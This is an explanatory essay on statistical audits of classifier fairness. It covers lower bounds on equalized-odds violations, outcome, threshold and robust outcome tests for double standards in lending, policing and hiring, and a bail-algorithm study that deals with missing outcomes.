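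Each additional group gives another check on the line, so the method works best for attributes with many values, such as state of residence. With only two groups, an auditor can sometimes get a third point by splitting one of them, for instance by age, if the base rates of the parts are known. This makes the test stricter, because error rates must also be equal across the parts.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. If the classifier had labeled 60% of the middle region, all three points would lie on the line. But a false positive rate of 0.20 and a true positive rate of 1 would also produce 60% there, and both differ from the rates in the other regions.

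For the same reason, the method gives no useful upper limit on how bad a classifier is. Sabato and Yom-Tov point out that even a perfect classifier could look terrible in the worst case. If 10% of people have a disease and the classifier labels 10%, it may have labeled the people who have the disease, or it may have missed all of them and be wrong about 20% of the population. Except in trivial cases, such as a classifier that labels nobody, these figures can prove that a classifier violates equalized odds but not that it satisfies the criterion.

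### The share of people treated differently

When the figures rule out equalized odds, Sabato and Yom-Tov measure how far the classifier departs from it by its unfairness, which they define as the share of the population that the classifier treats differently from a common baseline.

The baseline is a pair of error rates, f₀ and t₀, that would apply to everyone if the classifier were fair. The definition treats the real negatives in one group, whose actual false positive rate is f, as a mixture of people the classifier handles at the baseline rate and people it handles in some other way. It then takes the smallest possible size for the second part of the mixture.

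If f is below f₀, the smallest possible share comes from assuming that none of the rest get the label. The baseline part must then account for all the false positives, so f = (1 − s)f₀, where s is the share treated differently. If f is above f₀, the smallest share comes from assuming that all of the rest get the label. This gives

s(f₀, f) = 1 − f/f₀ when f is below f₀

s(f₀, f) = 1 − (1 − f)/(1 − f₀) when f is above f₀

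and zero when the two are equal. The same formula applies to the real positives, with t₀ and t in place of f₀ and f. If a group makes up a share w of the population, it contributes

w × [ (1 − b) × s(f₀, f) + b × s(t₀, t) ]

Unfairness is the sum of these contributions over all groups, using whichever baseline makes the sum smallest. It is zero exactly when the classifier satisfies equalized odds.

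The low-error classifier from the two-region example finds every real positive in both regions, so only the real negatives matter. Its false positive rate is two-sevenths in the left region and zero in the right. With a baseline rate of zero, it treats two-sevenths of the left region's negatives differently, which is 20% of that region and 10% of everyone. With a baseline of two-sevenths, it would treat all of the right region's negatives differently, because applying the baseline to any of them would produce some false positives. That is 15% of everyone. The unfairness is the smaller figure, 10%.

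When the error rates are known, the auditor only needs to try each group's own rate, plus 0 and 1, to find the best baseline. Between any two neighboring values among these, the sum is concave in the baseline, so its lowest point is at one end.

In *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022) compare their measure with the two usual measures of departure from equalized odds, which are the difference between error rates and their ratio. The difference is close to zero when a label is rare, and the ratio can grow without limit. They say their measure avoids both problems and would be high if one group were twice as likely as another to get a wrong diagnosis of a rare disease.

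Their formula doesn't support the claim about rare diseases. Suppose the classifier wrongly diagnoses 0.1% of healthy people in one half of the population and 0.2% in the other half. With a baseline of 0.1%, it treats only about one in a thousand healthy people in the second half differently, so the unfairness is about 0.05%, which is as easy to overlook as the difference in rates. In their work on cancer, the researchers divide unfairness by the cancer's prevalence. This makes the numbers readable, but they are no longer shares of the population.

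The measure does have the advantage of being on the same scale as error, since both count people. The next step depends on this.

### Finding the lower bound

The outsider doesn't know any group's t or f, so the method searches for the combination most favorable to the classifier. "Favorable" could mean least unfair or most accurate, and these can pull in opposite directions. Sabato and Yom-Tov therefore minimize a weighted average of the two, which they call the discrepancy:

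discrepancy = β × unfairness + (1 − β) × error

The auditor chooses a number β between 0 and 1. At β = 1 the result is the least unfairness consistent with the figures, and at β = 0 it is the least error. The least error is the average distance between a group's base rate and its label rate, weighted by the group's share of the population. Other values of β suit an auditor who can say how bad each kind of harm is relative to the other. If treating someone differently is three times as bad as getting the label wrong, β is 3/4.

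The minimization works as follows.

1. For each group, use the rate identity to express t in terms of f. This leaves one unknown per group, and since both rates must lie between 0 and 1, it also limits the values f can take.
2. Fix a baseline, f₀ and t₀. Each group can now be handled separately. Its contribution to the discrepancy is made of straight pieces and bends upward, so the lowest point is at one of at most four places: either end of the allowed range, the point where f equals f₀, or the point where t equals t₀.
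3. Add up the groups' lowest contributions. The total depends only on the baseline.
4. Find the baseline with the lowest total. That total is the bound.

Trying every baseline on a fine grid could take too long. Some cancers have rates of around one in a million, and a grid that fine in both directions has a trillion points. Sabato and Yom-Tov prove that it is enough to search a much smaller set, made up of a short list of individual baselines and, for each group, the line of baselines that would give exactly that group's label rate. The 2026 version speeds up the search along each line by using a fine grid only where the total can change quickly. The search finds the true minimum to within a tolerance that the auditor sets.

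In the three-region example, the best baseline is the line through the left and right regions, with f₀ = 0.35 and t₀ = 0.85. The classifier's label rate in the middle region must then be 20 percentage points below the baseline's. Withholding labels from real positives achieves this while treating the fewest people differently, because 85% of them would have received a label under the baseline. Their true positive rate falls from 0.85 to 0.45, which means treating 47% of them differently. Real positives make up half the region, so the people treated differently are 23.5% of the region and 7.8% of everyone. No classifier with these label rates can have lower unfairness.

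That solution is very inaccurate, with an error of 31.7%. The most accurate solution has an error of 10% and an unfairness of 10%. With β at one half, the first solution has a discrepancy of 19.8% and the second has a much better one of 10%. A classifier that attains the 7.8% bound is therefore rather implausible, and anyone who believes the classifier being tested is reasonably accurate should expect its unfairness to be higher.

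Repeating the calculation for many values of β gives a curve of the best possible pairs of unfairness and error, and the classifier's true pair cannot lie below it. If a company discloses one of the two figures, such as the error rate, the curve shows the lowest possible value of the other.

### How much the bound misses

A correct lower bound can still be too low to be useful. Sabato and Yom-Tov tested their bound on classifiers whose true unfairness they could calculate. They built 410 yes-or-no prediction problems from 1.1 million records in the 1990 US census, grouping people by the state where they worked. For each problem, they trained a linear model and a decision tree on half the records, then calculated both the bound and the true unfairness on the other half.

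Even with dozens of groups, the median bound was only 48% of the true unfairness for the linear models and 23% for the trees. For 97% of the classifiers, the bound was at least a tenth of the true value. The researchers suspect that trees did worse because they make decisions locally, which may make them less fair. But greater unfairness would explain a lower percentage only if a larger share of it were of a kind that leaves the label rates close to a straight line.

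With two groups, the bound can be much looser. The researchers tested this on the Adult income data and on the COMPAS data, which cover more than 5,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and are used to predict who will reoffend within two years. For each dataset, they trained a standard classifier and another that gave positive labels more weight. They did not test the COMPAS risk tool itself.

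| Data and classifier | Groups | True unfairness | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, standard | Sex | 5.10% | 0.52% |
| Adult, standard | Race | 4.79% | 0.27% |
| Adult, reweighted | Sex | 7.49% | 2.07% |
| Adult, reweighted | Race | 6.00% | 0.52% |
| COMPAS, standard | Race | 10.44% | 3.34% |
| COMPAS, reweighted | Race | 10.91% | 3.59% |

The Adult dataset has five racial categories, but about 95% of the people are in two of them, so it behaves much like a dataset with two groups.

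The top row shows why the bound is so low. The base rates are 10.88% for women and 29.98% for men, and the label rates are 8.45% and 27.21%. Under equalized odds, the line through these points would equal the false positive rate at a base rate of zero. It equals −2.2% there, which is impossible for a false positive rate, so the classifier violates equalized odds. However, a small adjustment would make the figures consistent with equalized odds. In the most favorable case, the classifier never wrongly labels a low earner, and it finds 90.8% of high-earning men and 77.7% of high-earning women. Treating a seventh of high-earning women differently is enough to explain that gap, and these women are a small part of the population.

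This imaginary classifier has an error of 2.66%, while the real one had 16.18%. Learning that a classifier is accurate would not raise the bound here, because the same solution has both the lowest error and the lowest unfairness. This often happens when every group's label rate is below its base rate, because the most accurate solution then has no false positives in any group and so treats all real negatives alike. For the reweighted Adult classifier with race as the attribute, however, the most accurate solution's error and unfairness are both 3.67%, but allowing an error of 4.57% lowers the unfairness to 0.52%.

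For the standard COMPAS classifier, the label rates alone are enough to prove the violation. The classifier labels 51.56% of African-American defendants and 28.15% of white defendants, a difference of 23.4 points, while the base rates differ by only 16.6 points. This result has the same pattern and the same limitation as the thieves example. Any classifier that flags people above a single cut-off can exaggerate differences in base rates this way.

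### Searches, polls and deaths

The same researchers also applied the method to classifiers whose true error rates were unknown. In one study, they tried to identify people with cancer from their Bing queries to find candidates for a patient study. Their classifier labeled a user positive for a type of cancer if, in the first half of 2019, the user had typed a phrase such as "I have" or "diagnosed with" followed by the cancer's name. It ignored queries that mentioned a relative or a pet, or that asked whether the user had the disease. The groups were US states, and the base rates came from official cancer statistics.

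They started with 18 cancers and dropped eight whose overall label rate was more than twice or less than half the true rate. For the rest, they divided unfairness and error by how common each cancer was. The least possible unfairness was 12% for breast cancer and 35% for stomach cancer, so for every 100 people with stomach cancer, the classifier treated at least 35 differently from the baseline. If the thyroid cancer classifier's unfairness was at most 18%, its error had to be at least 35%. Lung cancer looked the most promising for further work. This is a sensible use of the method because it weeds out poor classifiers before anyone pays for medical records to check them.

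It is less clear whether these numbers measure unfairness. If a company used the labels to guide people toward treatment, as the researchers suggest, users in some states would be more likely to miss out, and it would be reasonable to call that unfair. But the official statistics describe all residents of a state, while the labels describe Bing users, who may differ from other residents in age and health, and by more in some states than in others. Official incidence also counts only new cases, while someone who types "I have breast cancer" may have been diagnosed years ago. Either mismatch could push states off the line even if the classifier's error rates were the same everywhere.

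In another study, Sabato and Yom-Tov treated each of ten polls from before the 2016 US presidential election as an unknown classifier that predicts whether a person will vote for the Democratic candidate. They used the poll's forecast for a state as the label rate and the actual result as the base rate. They found that one of two polls published on November 6 must have had an unfairness of at least about 2% (5% in the 2026 version), while the other could have had less. They thought this might hint that the first poll's method was more biased.

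"Uneven accuracy" would be a better name for this, because a poll doesn't label individual voters or decide anything about them, and a violation of equalized odds by an imaginary classifier wrongs nobody. The researchers argue that polls that are more misleading in some places than in others raise a question of equity, because candidates use them to set priorities. That is a fair concern, but an ordinary comparison of polling errors by state would address it more directly. State samples can also be small, and sampling noise alone would scatter their results around the line, so even a perfectly uniform poll would show some "unfairness".

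The word fits worst in their study of cancer deaths. The "classifier" is a hypothetical rule that predicts death for diagnosed patients at the same national rate in every state, so its label rate in each state is the number of diagnoses multiplied by that rate. The true label is whether someone died of the cancer. The researchers take high unfairness to mean that many people either have an unusual form of the disease or are treated differently by the health system. Since nobody uses this rule, the result measures how much the relation between diagnoses and deaths varies from state to state.

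They then compared the results with other facts about each cancer. For the search queries, unfairness had a correlation of 0.50 with the cost of care. They called this strong, but with nine cancers, a correlation at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. For deaths, unfairness had a correlation of 0.79 with five-year survival across ten cancers, which is much less likely to arise by chance. They speculate that good treatment makes more difference when a cancer is survivable.

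A simpler explanation is that the correlation could appear even if treatment were equally good in every state. When nearly everyone with a diagnosis dies, diagnoses and deaths must closely follow each other in every state, so the rule is bound to fit. But when most patients survive, the number of diagnoses can vary a great deal without any change in deaths, for example because doctors in some states test more people.

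Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov have since used a more neutral name for the measure, "Disparate Conditional Prediction", in *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2025). The name describes a difference in predictions among people with the same true label, without implying that anyone is to blame. The 2026 paper on yes-or-no labels still uses "unfairness".

### More than two labels

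Many classifiers choose among several labels, such as diagnoses. Sabato and colleagues extend equalized odds to these classifiers by requiring the whole confusion matrix to be the same in every group. For any diagnoses A and B, the share of people with true diagnosis A who get label B must not depend on their group. They decided against requiring only that each true label have the same accuracy in every group, because this would treat all mistakes as equivalent. A classifier could then pass even if one group's misdiagnosed patients were sent home and the other group's were sent to a specialist. If some mistakes are equivalent, the auditor can merge them, which never increases the measured unfairness.

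More labels also require more groups. With two labels, the third group was the first that could test whether the groups share a confusion matrix. With five labels, a shared matrix has 20 unknowns and each group supplies four equations, so five groups are generally enough to determine it. The sixth group is then the first test, unless the matrix calculated from the first five already contains impossible rates.

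The exact unfairness also becomes harder to calculate. Even when the confusion matrices are known, the researchers have no efficient way to find it, so they calculate a lower and an upper limit. On census data, the upper limit was between 1 and 2.53 times the lower one. On records of 3.8 million American births, that ratio ranged from 1.09 to 1.71 for a decision tree that predicted the type of delivery.

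When only label rates and base rates are known, the main procedure improves a solution step by step and may stop before it reaches the true minimum. Its result is therefore at least as high as the unfairness that the figures can prove. If the result is low, the figures cannot prove any more unfairness than that. A high result is only a reason to look further, since a solution with less unfairness might exist. Treating all mistakes as equivalent gives a true lower bound, but it ignores any difference in the kinds of mistakes that groups suffer. In the tests on the census and birth records, the procedure's result was below the range for the true unfairness in all but one case.

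The researchers also applied this to British general elections from 1918 to 2019, using regions as the groups and a hypothetical classifier that predicted everyone would vote as they had in the previous election. A high value would suggest that voters in different regions had changed parties in different ways. The values showed clear trends over the century, but a similar study of education levels in US states found none. As with the cancer deaths, these values measure regional variation, and calling them unfairness would be misleading.

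### When the base rates are wrong

These results depend on accurate inputs, and base rates are usually the least reliable. An error in a group's base rate moves that group sideways on the graph and changes its expected label rate by the error times the slope of the line, t − f. In the three-region example the slope is 0.5, so an error of 5 points in the middle region's base rate changes its expected label rate by only 2.5 points. A base-rate error could account for the region's 40% label rate only if the true base rate were 10% instead of 50%. More accurate classifiers have steeper lines, so the same error changes their expected label rates more.

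In the extreme case, bad records can make a perfect classifier look unfair. Suppose three equally large groups have true base rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the classifier labels exactly the right people. If doctors in the middle group miss a quarter of the cases, the official base rate there is 15%. The classifier's label rate of 20% is now 5 points above the line, and the method reports an unfairness of at least 1.7%. The arithmetic is correct, but the fault is in the records. (Records that come from biased decisions can cause the same problem.)

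Sabato and Yom-Tov's formula can magnify errors in its inputs, although they say that if the figures fit a population within some distance of the true one, the calculated unfairness is within the same distance of the true value. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds with a false positive rate of 10%, and a group that makes up 1% of the population has no real positives. If someone records that group's label rate as 5% instead of 10%, the records are wrong for 0.05% of the population, but the calculated unfairness rises from zero to 0.5%, an error ten times as large.

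It is safer to give each input a range. Sabato and colleagues suggest this for testing whether a classifier could satisfy equalized odds. The shared error rates then have to reproduce each label rate only to within a margin of error, and an auditor can report a violation only if no line passes through all the margins. This is essential with many groups, because sampling error alone will keep the points from lying exactly on a line.

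The Home Office's graph covers enough nationalities for the straight-line test, but outsiders lack even rough ranges for the base rates.

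## What the later outcomes of the selected add

After a bank makes loans or the police search cars, an observer may be able to learn which borrowers repaid or which drivers had contraband. Comparing these outcomes between groups is a way to look for a double standard, where people of equal estimated risk or merit face different cut-offs. In this section, "bias" means such a double standard, except in the parts on hiring and bail, which also consider equalized odds.

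### Becker's test and Graham's version

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test in 1957 and returned to it in a 1993 lecture. Suppose a bank dislikes lending to black applicants. It will hold them to a higher standard, so its black borrowers should repay more often than its white borrowers. For police searches, the expected difference is reversed. If searches of black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching black drivers on weaker evidence.

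The outcome test is appealing because it doesn't seem to require the groups to be equally creditworthy. A benchmark test compares decision rates, so it can't distinguish a prejudiced bank from a fair one whose applicant groups differ in creditworthiness. Becker argued that if minority applicants are worse risks on average, a fair bank will accept fewer of them, but those it accepts should repay as often as other borrowers.

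The investor Paul Graham (2015), in *A Way to Detect Bias*, made a bolder claim. In some cases, he wrote, an outsider can detect bias in a selection process without knowing anything about the applicant pool. He set three conditions:

1. The outsider has at least a random sample of the selected applicants.
2. Somebody measures how they perform afterward.
3. The groups of applicants have roughly the same distribution of ability.

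His reasoning was the same as Becker's. His example was First Round Capital, a venture capital firm that had reported its startups with female founders outperformed the rest by 63%. He took this as evidence that the firm was biased against women. He conceded in a footnote that the firm had left out Uber, its most successful investment, which makes little sense in a business where the returns come from a few huge successes.

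Graham's third condition is demanding because it concerns only the people who apply. It can fail even when men and women in general are equally able, for example if women expect a hostile reception and only the strongest apply. When the condition holds, selection rates alone would reveal a double standard, because a single cut-off would select the same share of each group. The outcome test is still useful in that case because, as Graham points out, organizations guard data about who applied much more closely than data about whom they chose.

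### Infra-marginality

Graham's test can wrongly indicate bias when the groups' distributions differ. The statistician Chris Stucchio showed this with a counterexample from a commenter on the forum Hacker News. A scholarship committee accepts everyone with at least an 80% chance of graduating. Applicants' chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100% in group A and from 10% to 90% in group B, so both groups average 50%. The accepted applicants' chances range from 80% to 100% in group A, averaging 90%, and from 80% to 90% in group B, averaging 85%. By Graham's test, the committee is biased against group A, even though it used the same cut-off for everyone.

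(It also accepted 20% of group A and only 12.5% of group B, so a benchmark test would suggest bias against group B.)

Moving a cut-off changes the decision only for people close to it, whom economists call marginal. An average over everyone selected also includes people far above the cut-off, and one group may have more of them than another. This problem is called infra-marginality.

Gaebler and Goel show how the outcome test can mislead, using the example of a lender that approves every applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Among the approved borrowers, 71% of the blue group and 64% of the red group repay. Blue applicants are more likely to repay overall, so more of them are well above the cut-off. The outcome test would suggest that the lender holds the blue group to a higher standard, although the lender applies the same standard to both groups and approves blue applicants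 more often.

The distortion can be much larger. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which every white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and every black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. They find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers, which looks like strong evidence of discrimination against black drivers.

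Stucchio's remedy is to compare the weakest selected member of each group, since that person should be close to the cut-off. Even under one cut-off, the two minimums will differ somewhat by chance. To limit how often this happens, the analyst has to assume that at least some share h(x) of each group's selected members are within a distance x of the cut-off. If the groups have N₁ and N₂ selected members and share a cut-off, the probability of a gap of d or more between the minimums is at most

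(1 − h(d/2))^N₁ + (1 − h(d/2))^N₂

If h(x) = x and the gap is 0.14, the limit is 26% when the two groups have 20 and 50 selected members, so the gap is weak evidence. The limit falls to 0.3% when the groups have 80 and 200 selected members.

The method fails if one group has nobody near the cut-off, because that group's weakest member will then be far above the cut-off under any standard. Stucchio also says the method can't handle noisy measurements, which rules out most practical uses. Loans, for instance, are either repaid or not, so the weakest borrower in each group is just somebody who defaulted.

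### Estimating the cut-offs

The economists John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd had earlier addressed the problem with a model in which infra-marginality can't occur. In it, drivers who are likely to be searched respond by carrying contraband less often, until the success rate of searches equals the officers' cut-off. Critics objected that the model requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is.

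Simoiu and colleagues instead estimate the cut-offs, using what they call the threshold test. It assumes that each traffic stop works as follows:

1. The driver's probability of carrying contraband is a random draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One number sets the curve's average and another sets how spread out it is. Both depend on the driver's race and the police department.
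2. The officer searches the driver if this probability reaches the department's cut-off for drivers of that race.
3. A search finds contraband with exactly this probability.

For each race in each department, the data provide two numbers, the search rate and the success rate (or "hit rate"), but the model has three unknowns, the cut-off and the two numbers that describe the curve. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and only 800 observations, so many different sets of cut-offs would fit the data.

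The researchers close this gap by assuming that racial groups differ in the same way everywhere. For example, the odds that a stopped black driver has contraband, divided by the odds for a stopped white driver, must be the same in every department. This reduces the number of unknowns to 606. They also assume that departments' cut-offs for a given race cluster around a common value, which makes the estimates more stable for departments with few stops.

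They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014:

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated cut-off | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

Statewide, the simple benchmark and outcome tests both pointed to discrimination against black and Hispanic drivers, whom officers searched more often and with less success than white drivers. At the department level, both tests pointed to discrimination against black drivers in 57 departments, but their results conflicted in 42. In the one remaining department, both pointed to discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test, by contrast, found lower cut-offs for black and Hispanic drivers in nearly every department.

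The outcome test and the threshold test can disagree, as they did in Raleigh. Officers there searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches, respectively. By the outcome test, the lower rate for white drivers suggests that officers were harder on them. The threshold test suggests the opposite, because it estimated a lower cut-off for black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%). It also estimated that a larger share of black drivers were at the high-risk end.

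Simoiu and colleagues give three reasons to prefer the threshold test's answer. Two are that discrimination against white drivers would be surprising, given past research, and that all the tests find discrimination against Hispanic drivers in Raleigh, but neither is much evidence that the model is right. The third is better evidence. Stops of black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by the officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches succeed unusually often. That would raise the hit rate for black drivers even if officers also searched many other black drivers on weak grounds.

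The main result held when the researchers added random variation to the cut-offs and when they analyzed different years, times of day and age groups separately. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, the test found only small differences, as it should. They also repeated the analysis using only searches that legally require probable cause, which excluded any that a driver's probation status might have prompted. The estimated cut-offs rose to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for black drivers.

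However, the data don't record what officers suspected. If they reasonably accept weaker evidence when they suspect a more serious crime, and suspect such crimes more often when they search black drivers, the cut-offs would differ without discrimination. Gaebler and Goel also object that the estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine them. (Goel worked on both tests.)

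### Combining selection rates and outcomes

Gaebler and Goel's own proposal, the robust outcome test, is much simpler. It finds discrimination against a group only if the benchmark test and the outcome test both do. For loans, this means that the lender approves the group less often and the group's approved members repay more often.

They proved that this combination is reliable under one condition. Let R be a person's true probability of a good outcome, given everything the decision maker knows. The decision maker says yes to members of group 0 when R is at least t₀, and to members of group 1 when R is at least t₁. Suppose that

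- the selection rate is lower in group 1 than in group 0, but not zero, and
- selected members of group 1 have good outcomes more often than selected members of group 0.

Then t₁ is higher than t₀, provided that R has the monotone likelihood ratio property. This means that if f₀(r) and f₁(r) are the densities of R in the two groups, the ratio f₁(r)/f₀(r) either never falls or never rises as r increases. To picture this, line up all the applicants from the worst risk to the best. Group 1's share of the people at each point must keep rising along the line or keep falling, without turning back. (The simplest version of the theorem also assumes that both groups include people at every level of risk.)

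The definition of a double standard also covers faulty scores, because R is the true probability. In the version published in 2025, Gaebler and Goel note that a bank may apply the same cut-off to every group but use scores that underestimate how often one group repays. The bank then requires a higher true probability of repayment from that group, whether or not it means to. An auditor can therefore use the test on a black-box classifier without knowing whether the fault is in the scores or in the cut-off.

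The proof uses two consequences of the condition. At any common cut-off, the group with the higher base rate has at least as large a share of its members above it as the other group, and those members do at least as well on average. Suppose that group 1 does not face a higher cut-off.

If group 1 has a lower selection rate than group 0 but its selected members have better outcomes, group 1 must face a higher cut-off. Suppose its cut-off were the same or lower. If group 1 has the higher base rate, its selection rate would be at least as high as group 0's under a common cut-off, and a lower cut-off could only raise it. If group 1 has the lower base rate, its selected members would do no better than group 0's under a common cut-off, and a lower cut-off could only worsen their average outcome by letting in weaker people.

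By the same proof, an observer who knows which group has the higher base rate needs only one of the tests. If the condition holds and that group has the lower selection rate, this proves a double standard without any data on outcomes.

### When both tests are wrong

Without the condition, both tests can wrongly indicate discrimination against the same group. In a counterexample from Gaebler and Goel, a lender again uses a 50% cut-off for everybody. It approves 50% of the red group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the blue group, of whom 67% repay. The robust test would wrongly indicate discrimination against the blue group. The lender can tell good risks from bad ones more easily in the blue group, so the blue applicants' repayment probabilities are more spread out. More of them fall below the cut-off, and those above it tend to be further above it.

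Simoiu and colleagues had already published a worse example. Officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures fit cut-offs of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would be discrimination against red drivers, as both tests suggest. But they fit cut-offs of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers equally well, which would be discrimination against blue drivers. The researchers considered this situation quite ordinary. It could arise, for example, if innocent members of one group expect harassment and act as nervously as guilty members, making the two harder to tell apart.

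The value of the robust test depends on how often groups differ in this way. Gaebler and Goel checked data on applicants to an online lender, defendants with risk scores in Florida, pedestrians stopped by the New York police, and law students who would later take the bar exam. They estimated each person's risk and plotted how the groups' shares changed with it. The shares rose or fell fairly steadily in all four datasets, though never perfectly. The risk estimates were rough because the researchers lacked some of the information the decision makers had and could learn about repayment only from applicants who had received loans.

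They then used these estimated risks to simulate every combination of cut-offs for black and white people, from the lowest percentile of risk to the highest, and checked whether each test detected the resulting double standard. When the robust test gave a conclusive result, it was almost always right. With equal cut-offs, it was almost always inconclusive, as it should be. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination where there was none, or against the group that the cut-offs favored. This shows that the robust test still works under small departures from the condition, but the simulations didn't include large ones.

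If a company has detailed records on one group and thin records on another, its classifier will separate good and bad risks better in the first group, and the difference may well be large. When the groups have similar base rates and the cut-off is low enough to accept most people, the robust test can wrongly report discrimination against the well-documented group.

The test also misses many real double standards, especially when base rates are far apart. The group with the higher base rate will usually have both the higher selection rate and the better outcomes, unless the double standard is severe, and this pattern makes the result inconclusive. In the simulations, this happened most with the law students. An inconclusive result is therefore not evidence of fairness. Even when the test detects a double standard, it doesn't measure its size.

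### Police searches in California

Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian law enforcement agencies in 2022. In this setting, discrimination means a *lower* cut-off, so they looked for groups that officers searched more often and with less success. The test pointed to discrimination against black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. It was inconclusive in nearly all the others. By the ordinary outcome test, about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than black people.

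If the differences in search rates and hit rates were unrelated noise, about as many agencies would appear to discriminate against white people as against black people. Almost none appeared to discriminate against white people, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. (For a single agency, Gaebler and Goel suggest running a one-sided significance test on each difference and reporting the larger p-value.) But they couldn't check their condition on these data, because officers recorded many details only when they carried out a search. They assume it roughly holds for the New York stops.

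The analysis also covers only what happened after a stop. If officers stop black people on weaker grounds, a larger share of the black people they stop will be innocent, which lowers that group's base rate among those stopped. Gaebler and Goel think this is probably why white pedestrians had the higher base rate in the New York data.

The outcomes themselves must also be unbiased. Contraband is fairly easy to record accurately, but the only outcomes for the Home Office tool are the verdicts of the ministry's own investigators, so the robust test would be unreliable even if the ministry released those verdicts by nationality.

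### When the tests disagree

The robust test can be inconclusive even when a classifier's error rates clearly differ between groups. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. Half of the applicants in group A would be good at the job, but only a fifth of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates hired | 425 | 140 |
| Good candidates rejected | 75 | 60 |
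| Bad candidates hired | 125 | 120 |
| Bad candidates rejected | 375 | 680 |
| Selection rate | 55% | 26% |
| Share of hires who are bad | 23% | 46% |
| Share of good candidates rejected | 15% | 30% |

The benchmark test indicates bias against group B, because the company hires less than half as large a share of that group as of the other group. The outcome test indicates bias in favor of group B, because hires from that group turn out badly twice as often. The robust test is inconclusive because these two results conflict.

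The company nevertheless violates equalized odds, because both good and bad candidates are less likely to be hired if they belong to group B. It rejects good candidates from group B twice as often as those from group A, and it hires 15% of the bad candidates from group B but 25% of those from group A.

None of this proves a double standard. Suppose the company estimates each candidate's chance of being good. The estimates average 77% for hires and 17% for rejected candidates in group A, and 54% and 8% in group B. If each candidate's estimate equaled the average for hired or rejected candidates in their group, any common cut-off between 17% and 54% would produce this table. A double standard, with a cut-off of 20% for group A and 50% for group B, would produce the same table.

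An observer who knew the base rates could prove the violation of equalized odds without any outcomes. By the straight-line test from the previous section, with selection rates of 55% and 26% and base rates of 50% and 20%, equalized odds would require a true positive rate of 103%, which is impossible. Without the base rates, the observer could not prove it, because nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have performed. A real company could count the good and bad hires in this table, but not the good candidates it turned away.

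### The missing outcomes

This gap affects most classifiers that decide who gets an opportunity. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't calculate its true positive rate. It also can't use the applicants it accepted as a substitute, because it chose them for looking less risky. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) found a way to measure discrimination despite missing outcomes, using bail decisions in New York City. A judge decides whether to release each defendant before trial. Released defendants may commit misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Detained defendants can't, so nobody observes whether they would have done so if released.

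The researchers trained an algorithm to predict misconduct from 38 facts about the defendant and the case, excluding race. The algorithm, which was not a deployed system, recommended releasing the 73% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, the same share that the judges released. The researchers defined discrimination as a difference in its recommendations for white and black defendants who would behave the same way if released. This difference measures how far the recommendations depart from equalized odds, averaged over defendants who would commit misconduct and those who wouldn't.

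To calculate it, they needed two unknown numbers for each race:

- μ, the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released
- ρ, the share who would commit misconduct *and* whom the algorithm recommends releasing

If q is the share of the group that the algorithm recommends releasing, it recommends release for ρ/μ of those who would commit misconduct and (q − ρ)/(1 − μ) of those who wouldn't.

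The researchers estimated the unknown numbers from differences between judges. The city assigned judges to court shifts by a rotating calendar, so which judge a defendant got was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Some judges released far more defendants than others. A judge who released everybody would reveal μ directly, because every defendant's behavior would be visible. No judge did that, so the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%. They estimated ρ in the same way.

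The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges. Among the defendants whom judges had actually released, 26.6% of white defendants and 33.2% of black defendants committed misconduct. The estimates for all defendants were higher, at 34.6% and 43.6%. The estimates of ρ were 22.6% and 21.3%. Putting these into the formulas gives roughly the following:

| Share the algorithm recommends releasing | White | Black |
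|---|---|---|
| Defendants who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Defendants who would not | 85% | 83% |

Overall, the algorithm recommended release 10.4 percentage points more often for white defendants. Arnold and colleagues attributed 7.9 of those points to discrimination, with a standard error of 0.7. Other ways of extending the curves gave estimates of 8.0 and 8.6 points. A simpler algorithm, based on a widely used bail tool, had a gap of 9.1 points, of which they attributed 6.7 to discrimination.

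Nearly all of the difference is among defendants who would commit misconduct if released. The algorithm releases many more of the white defendants in this group. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the difference was not statistically significant at this release rate. Someone who cares mainly about needless detention therefore has much less reason to object than the overall difference suggests.

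Arnold and colleagues also don't establish a double standard, since the algorithm applied one cut-off to everybody's predicted risk. Their estimates imply that about 31% of the black defendants the algorithm would release would commit misconduct, compared with about 29% of the white ones. The algorithm is therefore slightly more lenient toward black defendants by the outcome test, but harsher toward them by the benchmark test. This is the same pattern as in the hiring table, so the robust test would again be inconclusive.

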